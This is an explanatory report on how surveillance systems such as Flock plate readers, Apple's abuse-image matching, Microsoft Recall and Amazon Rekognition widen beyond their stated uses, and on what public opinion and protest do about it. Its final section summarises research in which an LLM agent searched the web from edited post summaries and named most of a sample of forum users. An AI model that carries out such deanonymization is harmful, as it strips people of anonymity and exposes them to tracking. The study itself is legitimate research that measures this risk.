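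The hundreds of protest searches were a tiny share of the 12 million total; even 900 would be fewer than one in 13,000. EFF's claim in a later analysis that agencies use the networks for "virtually any whim" goes further than these figures support. The figures do show that dozens of agencies ran protest searches and that the system allowed it. A protest search can also reveal the movements of many people, so the number of searches understates the number of people affected.

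The logs also contain evidence of prejudice. Techdirt, citing EFF's analysis, reported that more than 80 agencies entered terms that stereotype Romani people, often without mentioning a suspected crime. Such an entry seems unlikely to be a lawful reason for a search. The logs are stronger evidence than a leaked plan or a theory of how surveillance spreads, because officers recorded their own reasons at the time.

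But officers who know that a search is improper can enter "investigation" as the reason. A simple audit can also miss many searches. In the small town of Tiburon, California, a local newspaper, The Ark, examined six months of logs and found 16,029 potentially illegal searches by 41 California agencies, 18 more agencies than the town's police had disclosed after their own audit. The police had looked for certain keywords, which would have missed nearly 97 percent of the searches, according to Local News Matters. Flock has since begun removing some details from the audit records, which EFF says puts its California customers in violation of state law. If that continues, outsiders may find it harder to repeat The Ark's review.

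*Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) reports Flock's statements that it can adapt its system to local laws and that a filter now blocks searches related to immigration in California. The safeguard arrived late in Santa Cruz, where Flock had to tell the city that agencies outside California had been able to search the city's data, contrary to state law. Santa Cruz, which had only eight cameras, ended its contract. Boston's police, with the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), demanded changes to a standard clause that gave Flock a perpetual license to disclose an agency's data for "investigative purposes".

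Not every city that left was unhappy with the results. Windsor, Connecticut, told Gioino that the cameras had provided valuable information and that its police had worked well with Flock. The mayor of Flagstaff, Arizona, had hoped to use the technology but concluded that the public wouldn't accept it. The number of ended contracts is therefore a better measure of lost support than of misuse.

Counts of the places that have dropped Flock vary because organizations use different starting dates and definitions. Gioino found that at least 30 cities cancelled between the start of 2025 and March 2026. The ACLU counted more than 55 localities in the year to July 2026, the month the Los Angeles police also dropped Flock (Curl, 2026, *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*). Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, counted 214 cities and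 counties since 2021, including 90 that left in August 2026 (TechSpot, 2026, *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace*).

Even the highest count is small compared with the more than 5,000 cities where Flock operated in March 2026. Ending a contract with Flock doesn't always end plate reading, since other companies sell similar cameras. But Tempe, Arizona, shut off all 33 of its readers in August and said it wouldn't hire a replacement, according to Centers (2026), in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*.

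### Who allowed the new uses

The six systems whose use widened differ in almost everything except how the new use began.

| System | Stated use | Early documented other use | Who allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 911 location | Finding emergency callers | Sale to other companies | The carriers |
| AirTag | Finding keys and bags | Stalking | Nobody; buyers acted alone |
| TraceTogether | Tracing infections | A murder investigation | Police, under an older general law |
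| San Diego streetlights | Saving energy, managing traffic | A homicide investigation | Police and other city departments |
| Delhi face recognition | Finding missing children | Screening a rally crowd | Police |
| Flock readers | Finding stolen cars and suspects | Searches about protests | Individual police agencies |

No legislature voted on the specific new use before it began in any of these cases. Volokh's account of how voters move from one plan to the next therefore better fits later stages, such as San Diego's decision to bring cameras back in 2023. The new use typically began when someone who had access, or could demand it, had a problem the system could solve. In San Diego and Singapore, that problem was a killing, which made refusing access unattractive.

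The cases also fit the prediction that wider uses rely mainly on existing equipment and data. Carriers, police and stalkers all used devices that somebody had bought for another reason. The Google–Apple system, by contrast, had millions of devices but no central record, and no police use of it comparable to Singapore's has become public. Only a few years have passed, though, and secret misuse by a government might not have been discovered.

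Records like these are very good evidence of how a system was used, but poor evidence of how often systems come to be used for more purposes, because reporters and campaigners request logs from systems that already worry them.

To estimate a rate, a researcher would have to list every city that bought the same sensors in the same years, before knowing what happened in each, and then obtain all of their access records. The list would need to include cities that bought lights without cameras, since police might have acquired cameras there anyway. San Diego, for example, bought another network specifically for the police after the first one shut down.

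## How the wording of a purpose changes what people accept

Public anger helped narrow police use of TraceTogether and end San Diego's license plate reading. How people react to a system depends partly on what they think it is for, and engineers start describing its purpose in research papers and patents long before there is a product.

### Calling people "objects"

In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) examined how computer vision, the field that teaches computers to interpret images, contributes to surveillance. They collected more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020 that were later cited in patents, along with more than 23,000 of those patents. *Nature* later published the work, as Trinity College Dublin announced.

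The team randomly selected 100 pairs of papers and patents from 2010 onward and read them closely. They classified each document by the most personal kind of data its technology could extract.

| Most personal data extracted | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Homes, offices, streets and other human spaces | 18% | 16% |
| Other data about people | 1% | 5% |
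| Unspecified, such as "objects" | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

Some documents used wording that made it hard to notice that a system could be used on people. One patent referred to "objects such as people and vehicles". A paper about classifying objects never mentioned humans in its text, but tiny labels in its first figure included "person" and "person sitting". This usage is reasonable to an engineer, because the same method may detect a cup or a pedestrian. But an outsider who searched the text for "person" would miss that the system could detect people.

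Kalluri and colleagues call such language obfuscating, but they give examples without counting how many documents use it. A field's habits of wording also don't show that anyone meant to hide something. Their categories are broad. A picture taken inside an office could put a paper under "human spaces," and a single sentence or figure could decide the classification. Half of the documents had only one coder. The sample contains only papers that patents cite, so the percentages may not hold for the rest of the field.

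For the full collection, the team searched by computer and counted any patent containing a word from their list as a surveillance patent. By this measure, the share of patent-cited papers that led to surveillance patents rose from 50 percent in the 1990s to 79 percent in the 2010s. They checked ten patents for each word and dropped ambiguous words such as "store", but a patent for a car that brakes for pedestrians would probably still count. The trend toward analyzing people is believable, but "surveillance" is a strong word for some of the patents this method counts.

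### Missing children and protesters

The best evidence on how readers react to such wording comes from surveys that cover several uses of the same technology. Kalluri and colleagues didn't test readers' reactions.

The National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers* reports a 2026 survey of 1,435 US adults. In the survey, 88.3 percent accepted using the readers to find missing or abducted children, but 17.7 percent accepted using them to monitor protests. Overall, 54.4 percent opposed police use of the readers in their community, so many people who opposed the readers still accepted using them to find children.

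This 70-point gap mostly measures what people think of the different uses. The Institute tested wording more directly by giving people accurate but one-sided messages about plate readers, which moved policy preferences by only 4.4 points in one direction and 3.0 in the other. Streetsblog NYC's *Support for camera enforcement increases when put in racial justice context* (2022) reports that support for speed and red-light cameras rose when researchers put them in the context of racial justice. But for plate readers, at least, naming a purpose people care about seems to matter far more than arguing for the device.

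*Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), a survey commissioned by the British Home Office, comes closer to changing only the purpose. A random sample of 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales read about a police van that scans the faces of passers-by and compares them with a watchlist. The scan would be the same whether the police were looking for suspects or vulnerable people, but 59 percent called it always or usually acceptable for finding suspects, compared with 65 percent for finding vulnerable people.

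The six-point effect is modest, perhaps because most people already approve of looking for suspects. Each person also judged both scenarios, and some may have wanted to be consistent. A survey that randomly gave each person one scenario would avoid this problem. Location made a bigger difference, with 81 percent accepting live face recognition at airports but only 37 percent on residential streets.

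Naming a serious crime changed even some firm answers. Of the 306 people who had said that police should never use live face recognition to find suspects, 54 percent accepted it for murder when they saw a list of offences, and only 30 percent still rejected it for every offence. Some had probably misread the first question, but others may not have been thinking of murder when they answered it.

A sympathetic purpose doesn't always attract more support. The poll closest to Ring's dog search is a Harris survey of 2,089 US adults from March 2026. KSL's *Americans support targeted AI surveillance, oppose 'indiscriminate' monitoring* reports that 59 percent supported using AI security cameras to help find missing children or lost pets, while 60 percent supported using them to detect suspicious behavior before it occurs. The question combined children with pets, so it doesn't show how many people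 would accept the cameras for pets alone. The poll's sponsor, LVT, sells security cameras, according to its own page, *Survey Shows Strong Support for Security Cameras and ALPR in Public Spaces*.

Polls that ask about different things can also produce results that seem opposed, even though the same person could sincerely agree with both. In February 2026, Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* reported support for facial recognition among 970 adults in England and Wales. Three months later, almost 60 percent of Britons told the polling firm Opinium that live face recognition was a step towards a surveillance state (McDonald, 2026, *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught by 'Big Brother'*).

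### Who runs the system

Older surveys suggest that acceptance depends on who operates the technology as well as on its purpose. *Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) surveyed 6,633 people in four countries in 2019 and analyzed the answers of the 6,099 who had heard of face recognition. It asked whether people would accept the technology if various organizations managed it.

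| Country | Central government | Private company | Public–private partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 60% | 17% | 53% |
| Germany | 37% | 15% | 58% |
| United Kingdom | 47% | 20% | 51% |
| United States | 35% | 30% | 48% |

Replacing a company with the government raised acceptance by 27 points in Britain but made little difference in the United States. Kostka and colleagues point out that private companies help supply almost every government system, so people may not have pictured the arrangements accurately. The survey also recruited people through phone apps and mobile websites for small rewards, which may have attracted people who like technology.

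Americans' answers varied more by operator when the question was about trust. In a 2019 Pew survey, 56 percent trusted law enforcement to use face recognition responsibly, compared with 36 percent for technology companies and 18 percent for advertisers, according to Security Magazine's *More Than Half of U.S. Adults Trust Law Enforcement*. When asked about using face recognition to track who enters or leaves an apartment building, which is close to what a doorbell with face recognition does, 36 percent found it acceptable.

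That same year, YouGov surveyed 4,109 UK adults for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group. IFSEC Global reported that 49 percent supported face recognition in day-to-day policing, while 67 percent opposed it in schools and 61 percent opposed it on public transport. In 2022, the Pew Research Center found that most Americans expected that widespread police use of face recognition would help find missing people and solve crimes. People can expect a tool to work without approving of it, although they often do both.

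### Whether one approval leads to the next

A sympathetic purpose usually raises acceptance of that use, by anywhere from almost nothing to 70 points. Function creep depends on whether accepting the first use also makes people more willing to accept the next one, as Volokh's account of changing attitudes would predict. None of these surveys tests for that effect.

In the National Policing Institute's survey, 54.4 percent opposed plate readers, but Police1's *Survey* reports that 60.4 percent would keep existing programs. At least 14.8 percent must have opposed the readers and still wanted to keep them. People may tolerate a system more readily once it is in place. But about three-quarters of those who would keep the programs wanted new restrictions, and the promise of restrictions may have persuaded them.

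Acceptance of face recognition has grown as the technology has spread. Morning Consult (2025) found that support among US voters rose from 42 percent in 2019 to 48 percent in August 2025. In Scotland, 72 percent of respondents supported police use in public spaces to help identify wanted people, six points more than in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Scottish public support the use of biometrics in policing*. People may have become used to the technology, but better software or greater fear of crime could also explain the increases, and neither survey has a comparison group of people the technology never reached.

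Greater familiarity doesn't reliably make people more accepting. Opinion of license plate readers worsened as more people heard about them. Carbonaro's *How Flock Cameras Could Hit Home Sales* cites polls by the progressive firm Data for Progress in which the share of likely US voters with an unfavorable view of Flock cameras rose from 41 percent in August 2026 to 52 percent in September. The share who hadn't heard enough to have an opinion fell from 37 to 24 percent, so many of the new critics were probably forming their first opinion. Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026) reports that 61 percent of Americans had heard about the cameras that September, after news of police misuse, and that a majority opposed police use of them.

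Kostka and colleagues found a similar split between individuals. In China and the United States, people who often used face recognition privately were more likely to accept it. In Germany, people who often encountered it in public were less likely to accept it. Neither pattern shows whether exposure or attitude came first, since someone who already likes the technology will use it more.

### A two-step experiment

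Psychologists have long studied a "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Researchers could test for something similar in surveillance by telling a large sample of adults that a city's traffic cameras could be adapted to match faces, then randomly assigning them to four groups:

- **Control:** they vote on an unrelated plan, such as new bus shelters.
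- **Readers:** they read a plan to use the cameras to find missing people with dementia, but don't vote on it.
- **Voters:** they read the same plan and vote for or against it.
- **Existing use:** they read that the city has already searched for people with dementia this way for two years.

Everyone would then say whether the police should use the cameras to find people wanted for shoplifting. The question should state the same cost for every group, so that money already spent can't explain a difference between groups. Half of each group should answer immediately and the other half after a month, since an effect that fades within weeks couldn't explain much of a change over years.

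If the readers accept the shoplifting search more often than the control group, hearing about the sympathetic use alone shifts opinion. If the voters accept it more often than the readers, the act of deciding also shifts opinion. Higher acceptance only in the existing-use group would suggest that people defer to what is already in place. Acceptance could also fall, because people who have read about a lost grandmother may see catching shoplifters as a poor reason to scan faces.

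The analysis has to include the voters who rejected the dementia plan. Those who approved it probably liked face recognition more to begin with, so comparing only them with the control group would produce an apparent slippery slope even if voting had changed nobody's mind.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

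people, where p is the share who accept the second use. If p is about one half, detecting a difference of 5 points takes roughly 1,570 people per group, or 6,300 in all. A difference of 3 points, about what the one-sided messages on plate readers achieved, takes more than 4,300 per group. Analyzing the immediate and delayed answers separately would double these numbers. An ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 people could easily miss a real effect.

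A questionnaire also can't reproduce the effect of living with cameras for years. A city that already planned to install cameras for a narrow purpose could draw lots to decide which districts got them first, then ask residents of every district about wider uses a year later. Researchers could adapt the list of uses from the continuum for plate readers in *Community Support for License Plate Recognition* (Merola, Lum and colleagues, 2014), which also reports a survey of 457 residents.

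### Attitudes, purchases and protest

Even a well-designed survey might not have predicted the reaction to Ring's advertisement. Many viewers assumed Search Party could also identify people walking past their doors, according to Axios' *Doorbell cams, surveillance tech face growing backlash* (2026). A survey that described a search only for dogs would have measured reactions to a limit that many viewers didn't know about or didn't believe.

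Purchases are hard to predict because buyers and bystanders have different interests, and the same person can enjoy recording but dislike being recorded. ConsumerAffairs' *Most Americans worry about being secretly recorded by smart wearables* (2026) reported a Security.org survey in which 72 percent of Americans said they worried about being secretly recorded by wearable cameras. Yet demand for Meta's glasses kept growing, according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026), and 39 percent of US households own a video doorbell, according to PetaPixel's *39% of Americans Now Have a Video Doorbell at Home* (2026). Among 103 owners of smart glasses in the *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026), only 4 percent said they always told people nearby that they were recording in public, and 46 percent said they rarely or never did. The sample is tiny,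 but it suggests that many owners don't act on the public's worry about being recorded.

Bell (2026), in *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them*, reported that online criticism was affecting whether owners wore their glasses at all, so sales figures aren't conclusive evidence of what buyers think either.

Acting on an opinion also requires giving something up. In the Home Office survey, 67 percent said live face recognition wouldn't affect whether they entered an area, and only 4 percent said they would avoid it completely. Carbonaro reports that 29 percent of 2,000 US adults would rule out living in a community with a plate-reader policy they opposed, while 42 percent would not. These answers are only predictions, and people may care less about the cameras once they have found a house they like.

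Protest doesn't need majority support. Only 4 percent of the Home Office's respondents strongly opposed police face recognition, but 4 percent of the roughly 50 million people aged 16 and over in England and Wales is about two million people.

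## When protest reversed a launch and when it did not

A company that faces protest over a surveillance feature may cancel it, with no announced plan to bring it back. It may narrow the feature, for instance by making it opt-in or refusing some customers. It may also postpone the launch, or relaunch the feature later in the same or a changed form. One feature can go through several of these outcomes in turn, so a reversal that looks final may turn out to be temporary.

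### Apple's plan to detect known abuse images

In August 2021 Apple announced a system with one of the most sympathetic stated uses possible, detecting known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). iPhones in the United States would check photos for this material before uploading them to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage.

Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) explains that a program called NeuralHash turns each image into a number, its hash, which stays the same if someone slightly crops the picture, resizes it or removes the color. The phone would have compared each hash with a list that child safety organizations had computed from known abuse images. Because the software would not have judged what a picture showed, neither a new photograph of abuse nor a parent's picture of a child in the bath would have matched the list, except by accident.

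The phone could not determine whether a photo matched. It would encrypt each result, along with a low-resolution copy of the photo, in a "safety voucher" and upload the voucher with the picture. Apple could open the vouchers of matching photos only after an account had reached a threshold number of matches. Each match would in effect supply one piece of a key. If the threshold were ten, any ten pieces would make the key, and fewer would reveal nothing. Apple's staff would then look at the low-resolution copies. If these showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such cases.

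Apple chose a first threshold of 30 images. In a test on 100 million ordinary photographs, Apple (2021) found three false matches. It then assumed a much worse rate of one in a million, and promised that fewer than one account in a trillion would be flagged wrongly. If false matches are independent, and λ is the number expected in a library (the number of photos times the error rate), the chance of at least 30 is roughly

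λ³⁰ × e^(−λ) / 30!

as long as λ is small. For a library of a million photos, λ is 1 and the chance is about one in 10³³. It stays below one in a trillion until the library holds more than five million photos. The weak point is independence. Twenty nearly identical shots of one scene may share a hash, so one accidental match could become twenty. Apple planned to run a second, different hash on flagged pictures before any person looked at them, which would catch most such accidents.

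Critics worried more about what the list might include than about accidents. As with a face gallery, the matching program works the same way whatever is on the list, so a government could demand that Apple add protest posters or banned cartoons. Phone owners could not have checked the list, because Apple encrypted it. EFF warned that the plan would "give ammunition to authoritarian governments wishing to expand surveillance".

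Apple responded within weeks by tightening the plan. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* reports that the company would use only hashes from clearinghouses in more than one country, and that it published the threshold. Each hash had to come from organizations working under different governments. Every iPhone would carry the same list, so Apple could not give one person a special version to target them. Outside auditors could check how Apple had built the list. Apple also promised to refuse any request to add other images.

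These rules would have made it hard for one government to add a picture secretly, but they offered less protection against a government that openly passed a law ordering Apple to change both the list and its reviewers' instructions. Apple could then have kept its promise only by fighting the law or leaving the country.

On September 3, 2021, about four weeks after the announcement, Apple postponed the plan. By then EFF supporters had delivered a petition with more than 60,000 signatures, and some Apple employees had joined the criticism, according to Cult of Mac. In December 2022 Apple cancelled the plan, saying that children could be protected "without companies combing through personal data". It also extended encryption in iCloud that month, as IAPP's *Apple to expand encryption in its cloud backups, halts CSAM rollout* describes.

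Apple gave its fullest reasons in 2023, when a child safety group called the Heat Initiative demanded an explanation. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to bulk surveillance and "a desire to search other encrypted messaging systems", according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). Apple was now making the same slippery-slope argument that it had tried to answer two years earlier with rules about the list.

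The cancellation led to lawsuits against Apple. In December 2024 a woman whose relative had abused her and shared pictures of the abuse sued the company in federal court in California, the New York Times reported. She sought to represent up to 2,680 victims and argued that Apple had announced a way to find such images and then failed to use it. West Virginia's attorney general brought a similar case in February 2026. Apple would probably have faced some legal risk if it had built the system, too.

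### Microsoft's Recall

In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, software for a new line of laptops called Copilot+ PCs. It was meant to help people find things they had already seen on their computers. Recall regularly saved pictures of the screen and let the user search them, for instance for a document needed in a meeting. According to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2024), Recall had received little or no outside testing because Microsoft wanted a launch-day surprise.

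Security experts found serious problems with Recall within days. The early version stored passwords, financial details and private keys in unsecured text files, according to ITPro's *Third time lucky?*, so anyone who broke into the laptop could read months of its owner's activity. According to CRN's *Microsoft Makes Security, Privacy Changes To Recall Feature For Copilot+ PCs*, one expert warned on May 22 that this would endanger journalists' sources. Britain's data protection regulator also asked Microsoft about its safeguards.

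In early June Microsoft made Recall opt-in, required users to prove their identity before searching, and promised more encryption. The criticism continued. On June 13, five days before the planned release, Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) announced that volunteer testers would get Recall first. The company later delayed the test version to October and then November, according to ITPro's *Microsoft is doubling down on Windows Recall*.

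Microsoft redesigned Recall substantially. It moved the sensitive operations into a protected part of the computer that other programs cannot read, and Recall now tries to leave out passwords and card numbers. Windows Central's *Anything sensitive is always encrypted* (2024) explains that users can remove Recall completely and that its screenshots never go to Microsoft's cloud.

Recall reached ordinary users in spring 2025. By May, an anonymous user of Microsoft's support forum was asking how to remove it, and didn't trust that turning it off would stop it from recording (*removing recall*, 2025). The redesign also did little for bystanders. A private message sent to a Recall user may end up in that user's archive, and the opt-in gives the sender no say.

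Early in 2026 Microsoft was reconsidering the feature again, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft is walking back Windows 11’s AI overload*. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft stops aggressive AI push on Windows 11* reported that the company thought the current version had not worked as intended and wanted to rework it, possibly under another name, rather than drop it. A new name would make it harder for users to connect the next version with the 2024 protest.

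### Amazon's pause on police face recognition

Rekognition is an Amazon cloud service that can analyze images and compare faces. In 2018 the ACLU used it to compare members of Congress with mug shots, and it wrongly matched 28 of the members. Amazon disputed the test. According to Privacy SOS, a site on surveillance, about 70 organizations and some shareholders had already asked Amazon to stop selling the service to police, and employees later did the same. Amazon refused for two years. CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year* reports that Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, argued that face recognition had reunited hundreds of missing children with their parents.

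Amazon changed its position on June 10, 2020, 16 days after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. Earlier that week, IBM had announced that it would stop selling face recognition (Fortune, 2020). Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* let groups that search for missing children and trafficking victims keep using the software, and said the year might give Congress time to pass suitable rules.

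Congress did not pass rules for facial recognition, and in May 2021 Amazon extended its pause on police use of its software "until further notice". More than five years later, lawmakers were still introducing bills. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) describes one that would require federal agencies to get explicit permission from Congress before using biometric systems.

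The May 2026 service terms for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, still include the pause. It applies to the face comparison feature when "police departments" use it "in connection with criminal investigations". The terms also require a broader group, "law enforcement agencies", to have a trained person check any match before acting on it. AWS may have kept those rules for when the pause ends. The rules may also mean that the pause never covered some investigators, such as federal agents.

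The most prominent accusation that Amazon broke its promise came from S.T.O.P., a New York group that campaigns against surveillance. In January 2024 a Justice Department inventory had revealed that the FBI was using Rekognition in a project called Tyr, according to Computer Weekly. Whether the accusation is correct depends on which Rekognition features the FBI used and whether the FBI counts as a police department.

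Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, alleged in a British lawsuit that British police had run Rekognition on millions of mug shots. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* (2024) could not verify his documents and found some of their claims too broad. Amazon denied breaching the pause.

The pause does not mention armies. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 and had told Amazon it intended to use Rekognition on Palestinians' faces, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* notes that the leaked documents do not show that a Rekognition match led to any particular arrest, and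 that AWS said it could not see what customers do with its services.

If so, AWS would also have trouble detecting a police department that ignored the pause. The public evidence doesn't prove a breach of the written terms. But those terms restrict much less than many people probably thought in 2020, when the headline was that Amazon had stopped police from using its face recognition.

### The outcomes compared

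The table leaves out the carriers' sale of phone locations, because it never had a public launch to reverse, and the Google–Apple contact-tracing system, because police are not known to have used it. Times run from the trigger to the first substantial response, unless the table says otherwise.

| Case | Trigger | Time to response | Withdrawn | Remained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple photo matching | Announcement, 2021 | 4 weeks | The whole plan, after 16 months | Separate child-safety warnings in Messages | Postponed, then cancelled |
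| Recall | Experts' findings, 2024 | About 3 weeks | June release, on-by-default setting | Opt-in, encrypted version | Postponed, narrowed, relaunched |
| Rekognition | Killing of George Floyd, 2020 | 16 days, but 2 years after the first demands | Face comparison for police departments | Missing-person searches, other customers | Narrowed |
| Ring–Flock link | Super Bowl advertisement, 2026 | 4 days | Planned integration | Ring's own police requests | Cancelled |
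| Search Party | The same advertisement | No reversal | Nothing | Whole feature, later expanded | Unchanged |
| Ring and Google face alerts | Lawsuits, 2026 | No reversal by November | Nothing | Whole feature | Unchanged |
| NameTag | WIRED's report, 2026 | 1 day | Code in the app | Meta's freedom to restore it | Unclear |
| Facebook photo tagging | Lawsuits | 11 years after launch | Tagging and a billion faceprints | Two narrower uses since 2024 | Cancelled, partly relaunched |
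| AirTag | Reports of stalking | First change soon after launch | Long wait before a warning sound | The tag, with more warnings | Narrowed |
| TraceTogether | Police access revealed, 2021 | About a month | Police use for lesser crimes | Contact tracing, some police use | Narrowed |
| San Diego streetlights | News reports, 2019 | More than a year | All sensors | Energy-saving bulbs | Cancelled, then relaunched for police |
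| San Diego plate readers | Police tracked an officer and a victim, 2026 | 4 days after the report | Use of Flock | Data saved as evidence | Cancelled |
| Flock in other cities | Reports of misuse | Varied | Dozens of contracts or more | Thousands of other cities | Cancelled locally |
| Delhi face recognition | Report on a rally, 2019 | No known reversal | Nothing | Police use, later expanded | Unchanged |

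A company can also replace an arrangement it has cancelled. In 2024, Ring ended an earlier arrangement for supplying footage to police, and less than two years later it announced the Flock link, according to Reason's *Ring Drops Controversial Partner After Super Bowl Ad Backlash*. *When neighbourhood watch becomes a biometric surveillance network* (Sampson, 2026) describes the arrival of Ring's neighborhood service in Britain and the worry that watch groups there could become extensions of police surveillance.

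### Possible explanations

The fastest responses, over NameTag, the Flock link and San Diego's plate readers, all followed vivid events. The effect is clearer with Rekognition, because Amazon had heard nearly all the arguments against police use by 2018 but acted only after a killing that had nothing to do with face recognition. However, Ring kept Search Party after the Super Bowl advertisement, which was just as vivid. Vivid events seem to explain the timing of reversals better than whether they happen.

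Protest might also be more likely to reverse a launch when a company can decide alone. Apple and Microsoft could change their plans without a vote. But San Diego's council acted as quickly as Ring, and a company that decides alone can later restore the feature it withdrew.

A third possibility is that companies give up features their products don't need. People will buy an iPhone that doesn't check photos, but an AirTag that can't be tracked is useless. The table shows a related pattern. Apple's photo matching, Recall, the Flock link and NameTag had not reached the general public when the protest began, and their makers withdrew or postponed all four. Companies and governments kept most of the features that people were already using, often with new limits, as the Collingridge dilemma would predict. Facebook's tagging and the San Diego cameras are exceptions, and the pattern needs testing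 on other cases.

Legal liability could explain why Facebook closed its tagging system after the Illinois settlement and why Ring does not offer its face alerts in Illinois or Texas. But elsewhere, lawsuits have not yet made Ring or Google withdraw the same kind of feature, and Apple's critics are using liability to push for more scanning.

Dissent from staff and experts has a mixed record. Microsoft acted quickly when security researchers found specific faults that its engineers could fix. Amazon spent two years ignoring employees and shareholders whose objections it could have met only by giving up a whole class of customers. Experts may have more influence when they can propose a fix, but two companies are too few to show this.

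The table can't separate these explanations. Five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways, and there are only 14 rows. Several rows also overlap, since two share one advertisement, two come from San Diego, and Amazon owns both Ring and Rekognition. The companies' decisions may have influenced each other, as when Amazon acted in the same week as IBM.

### An invented example of selection bias

Relying on press coverage can greatly inflate an estimate of how often products launched for sympathetic uses acquire wider ones. Suppose that companies launch 100 such products and 20 later acquire wider uses. Reporters cover 15 of those 20, because a camera sold to find lost dogs is newsworthy when it starts tracking people, but only 4 of the 80 that stay narrow. An estimate based on press coverage would be 15 of 19, or about 79%, when the true rate is 20%.

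A researcher who collected the press coverage would find 19 products, 15 of which had widened. Even if the researcher classified all 19 correctly, the resulting rate would be 79 percent, compared with a true rate of 20 percent.

Collecting more launches would not remove the bias. With 1,000 launches and the same coverage, the researcher would find 190 products and still get 79 percent. More balanced coverage would greatly reduce the bias. If reporters covered 40 of the original 80 narrow products, the share would fall to 15 of 55, or 27 percent.

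The same problem affects estimates of how often protest works. Newspapers may never report a petition that a company ignores, which would make protest look more successful than it is. But companies sometimes drop plans before outsiders hear of them, partly because they expect protest. Meta may have done this when it left face recognition out of its first camera glasses. Nobody knows which kind of missing case is more common.

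### What a reversal can cost

A reversal can also remove something useful, such as the names that blind users used to hear in Facebook's photo descriptions. Apple's cancellation had a more serious consequence, because people can store known abuse images in iCloud without the check that Apple had designed. The cancellation may still have been right, since the matching system carried its own risks, but it harms the victims who sued and doesn't harm most of the protesters.

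A narrower reversal can avoid some of this. Amazon exempted searches for missing people, so the groups doing that work kept their tool. The exemption also has a risk, because it preserves the software, contracts and trained staff that a wider use would need.

Some protests rest on a mistaken account of the feature. EFF told supporters in 2021 that Apple would put "photo and message scanning software in every device". Apple had announced two unrelated systems, as iMore's *Apple Child Safety & CSAM Detection* stressed at the time. The Messages system would look for nudity only on children's accounts whose parents had turned it on. It would not compare pictures with any list of abuse images or report anything to Apple or the police. The other system would have checked only photos being uploaded to iCloud.

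The Messages feature deserved scrutiny for different reasons. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* raised the concern that the feature's warnings could expose gay and transgender children to hostile parents. EFF's strongest objection, that governments could press Apple to widen the list, also did not depend on the mistake.

Ring's critics made a similar error when they assumed that the dog search could already identify people. The Flock link had never launched, so *Reason* made a smaller error when it wrote that ending the link may have made it a little harder for police to get footage without a warrant.

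## Tests of AI models that identify people and places

Protesters could demand that Apple drop its photo matching or that Ring drop its link with Flock, because each was a separate feature the company could remove. A general-purpose AI model has no such feature for finding people. It can read someone's posts, search the web, interpret a photograph and compare what it finds, and people use each of these skills every day for homework, shopping and office work. Anyone who combines them has much of what a surveillance product offers, although nobody built or launched one. Several research teams have measured how well the combination works.

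### From personal traits to names

A few ordinary facts can be enough to identify a person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that a ZIP code, birth date and gender are enough to identify 87 percent of Americans. They also build on a 2008 attack by Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, who matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public IMDb profiles. Both methods needed structured data, so for years a human investigator had to read through forum posts and extract the facts to match.

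According to Lermen and colleagues, Robin Staab and others showed in 2024 that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary posts. A 2025 system called AutoProfiler, made of four cooperating AI agents, extracted such traits with 85 to 92 percent accuracy, but its developers still searched LinkedIn by hand to connect the traits to real people. Knowing that a writer is a nurse in her thirties in Leeds, for example, reduces the number of people she could be but doesn't identify her.

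### Naming the person behind an account

Lermen and colleagues tested whether an agent could carry out every step of identifying someone. They needed accounts whose owners they already knew so that they could check the agent's answers, and they thought it wrong to unmask people who were really trying to stay anonymous. They therefore chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarized each user's posts, then removed details that would lead straight to the person in a search engine, such as names, usernames, personal websites and code repositories. It kept universities, colleagues' names, local cafes, ages and hobbies, because these point to somebody else or to too many people.

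The agent received this edited description, searched the web over many steps, and either named somebody or gave up. It correctly named 226 of the 338 targets, a recall of 67 percent. It named 25 others wrongly, so 90 percent of the names it gave were right (its precision). Each run cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name, for work that might take a human investigator hours.

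The team ran the same kind of test on three smaller groups.

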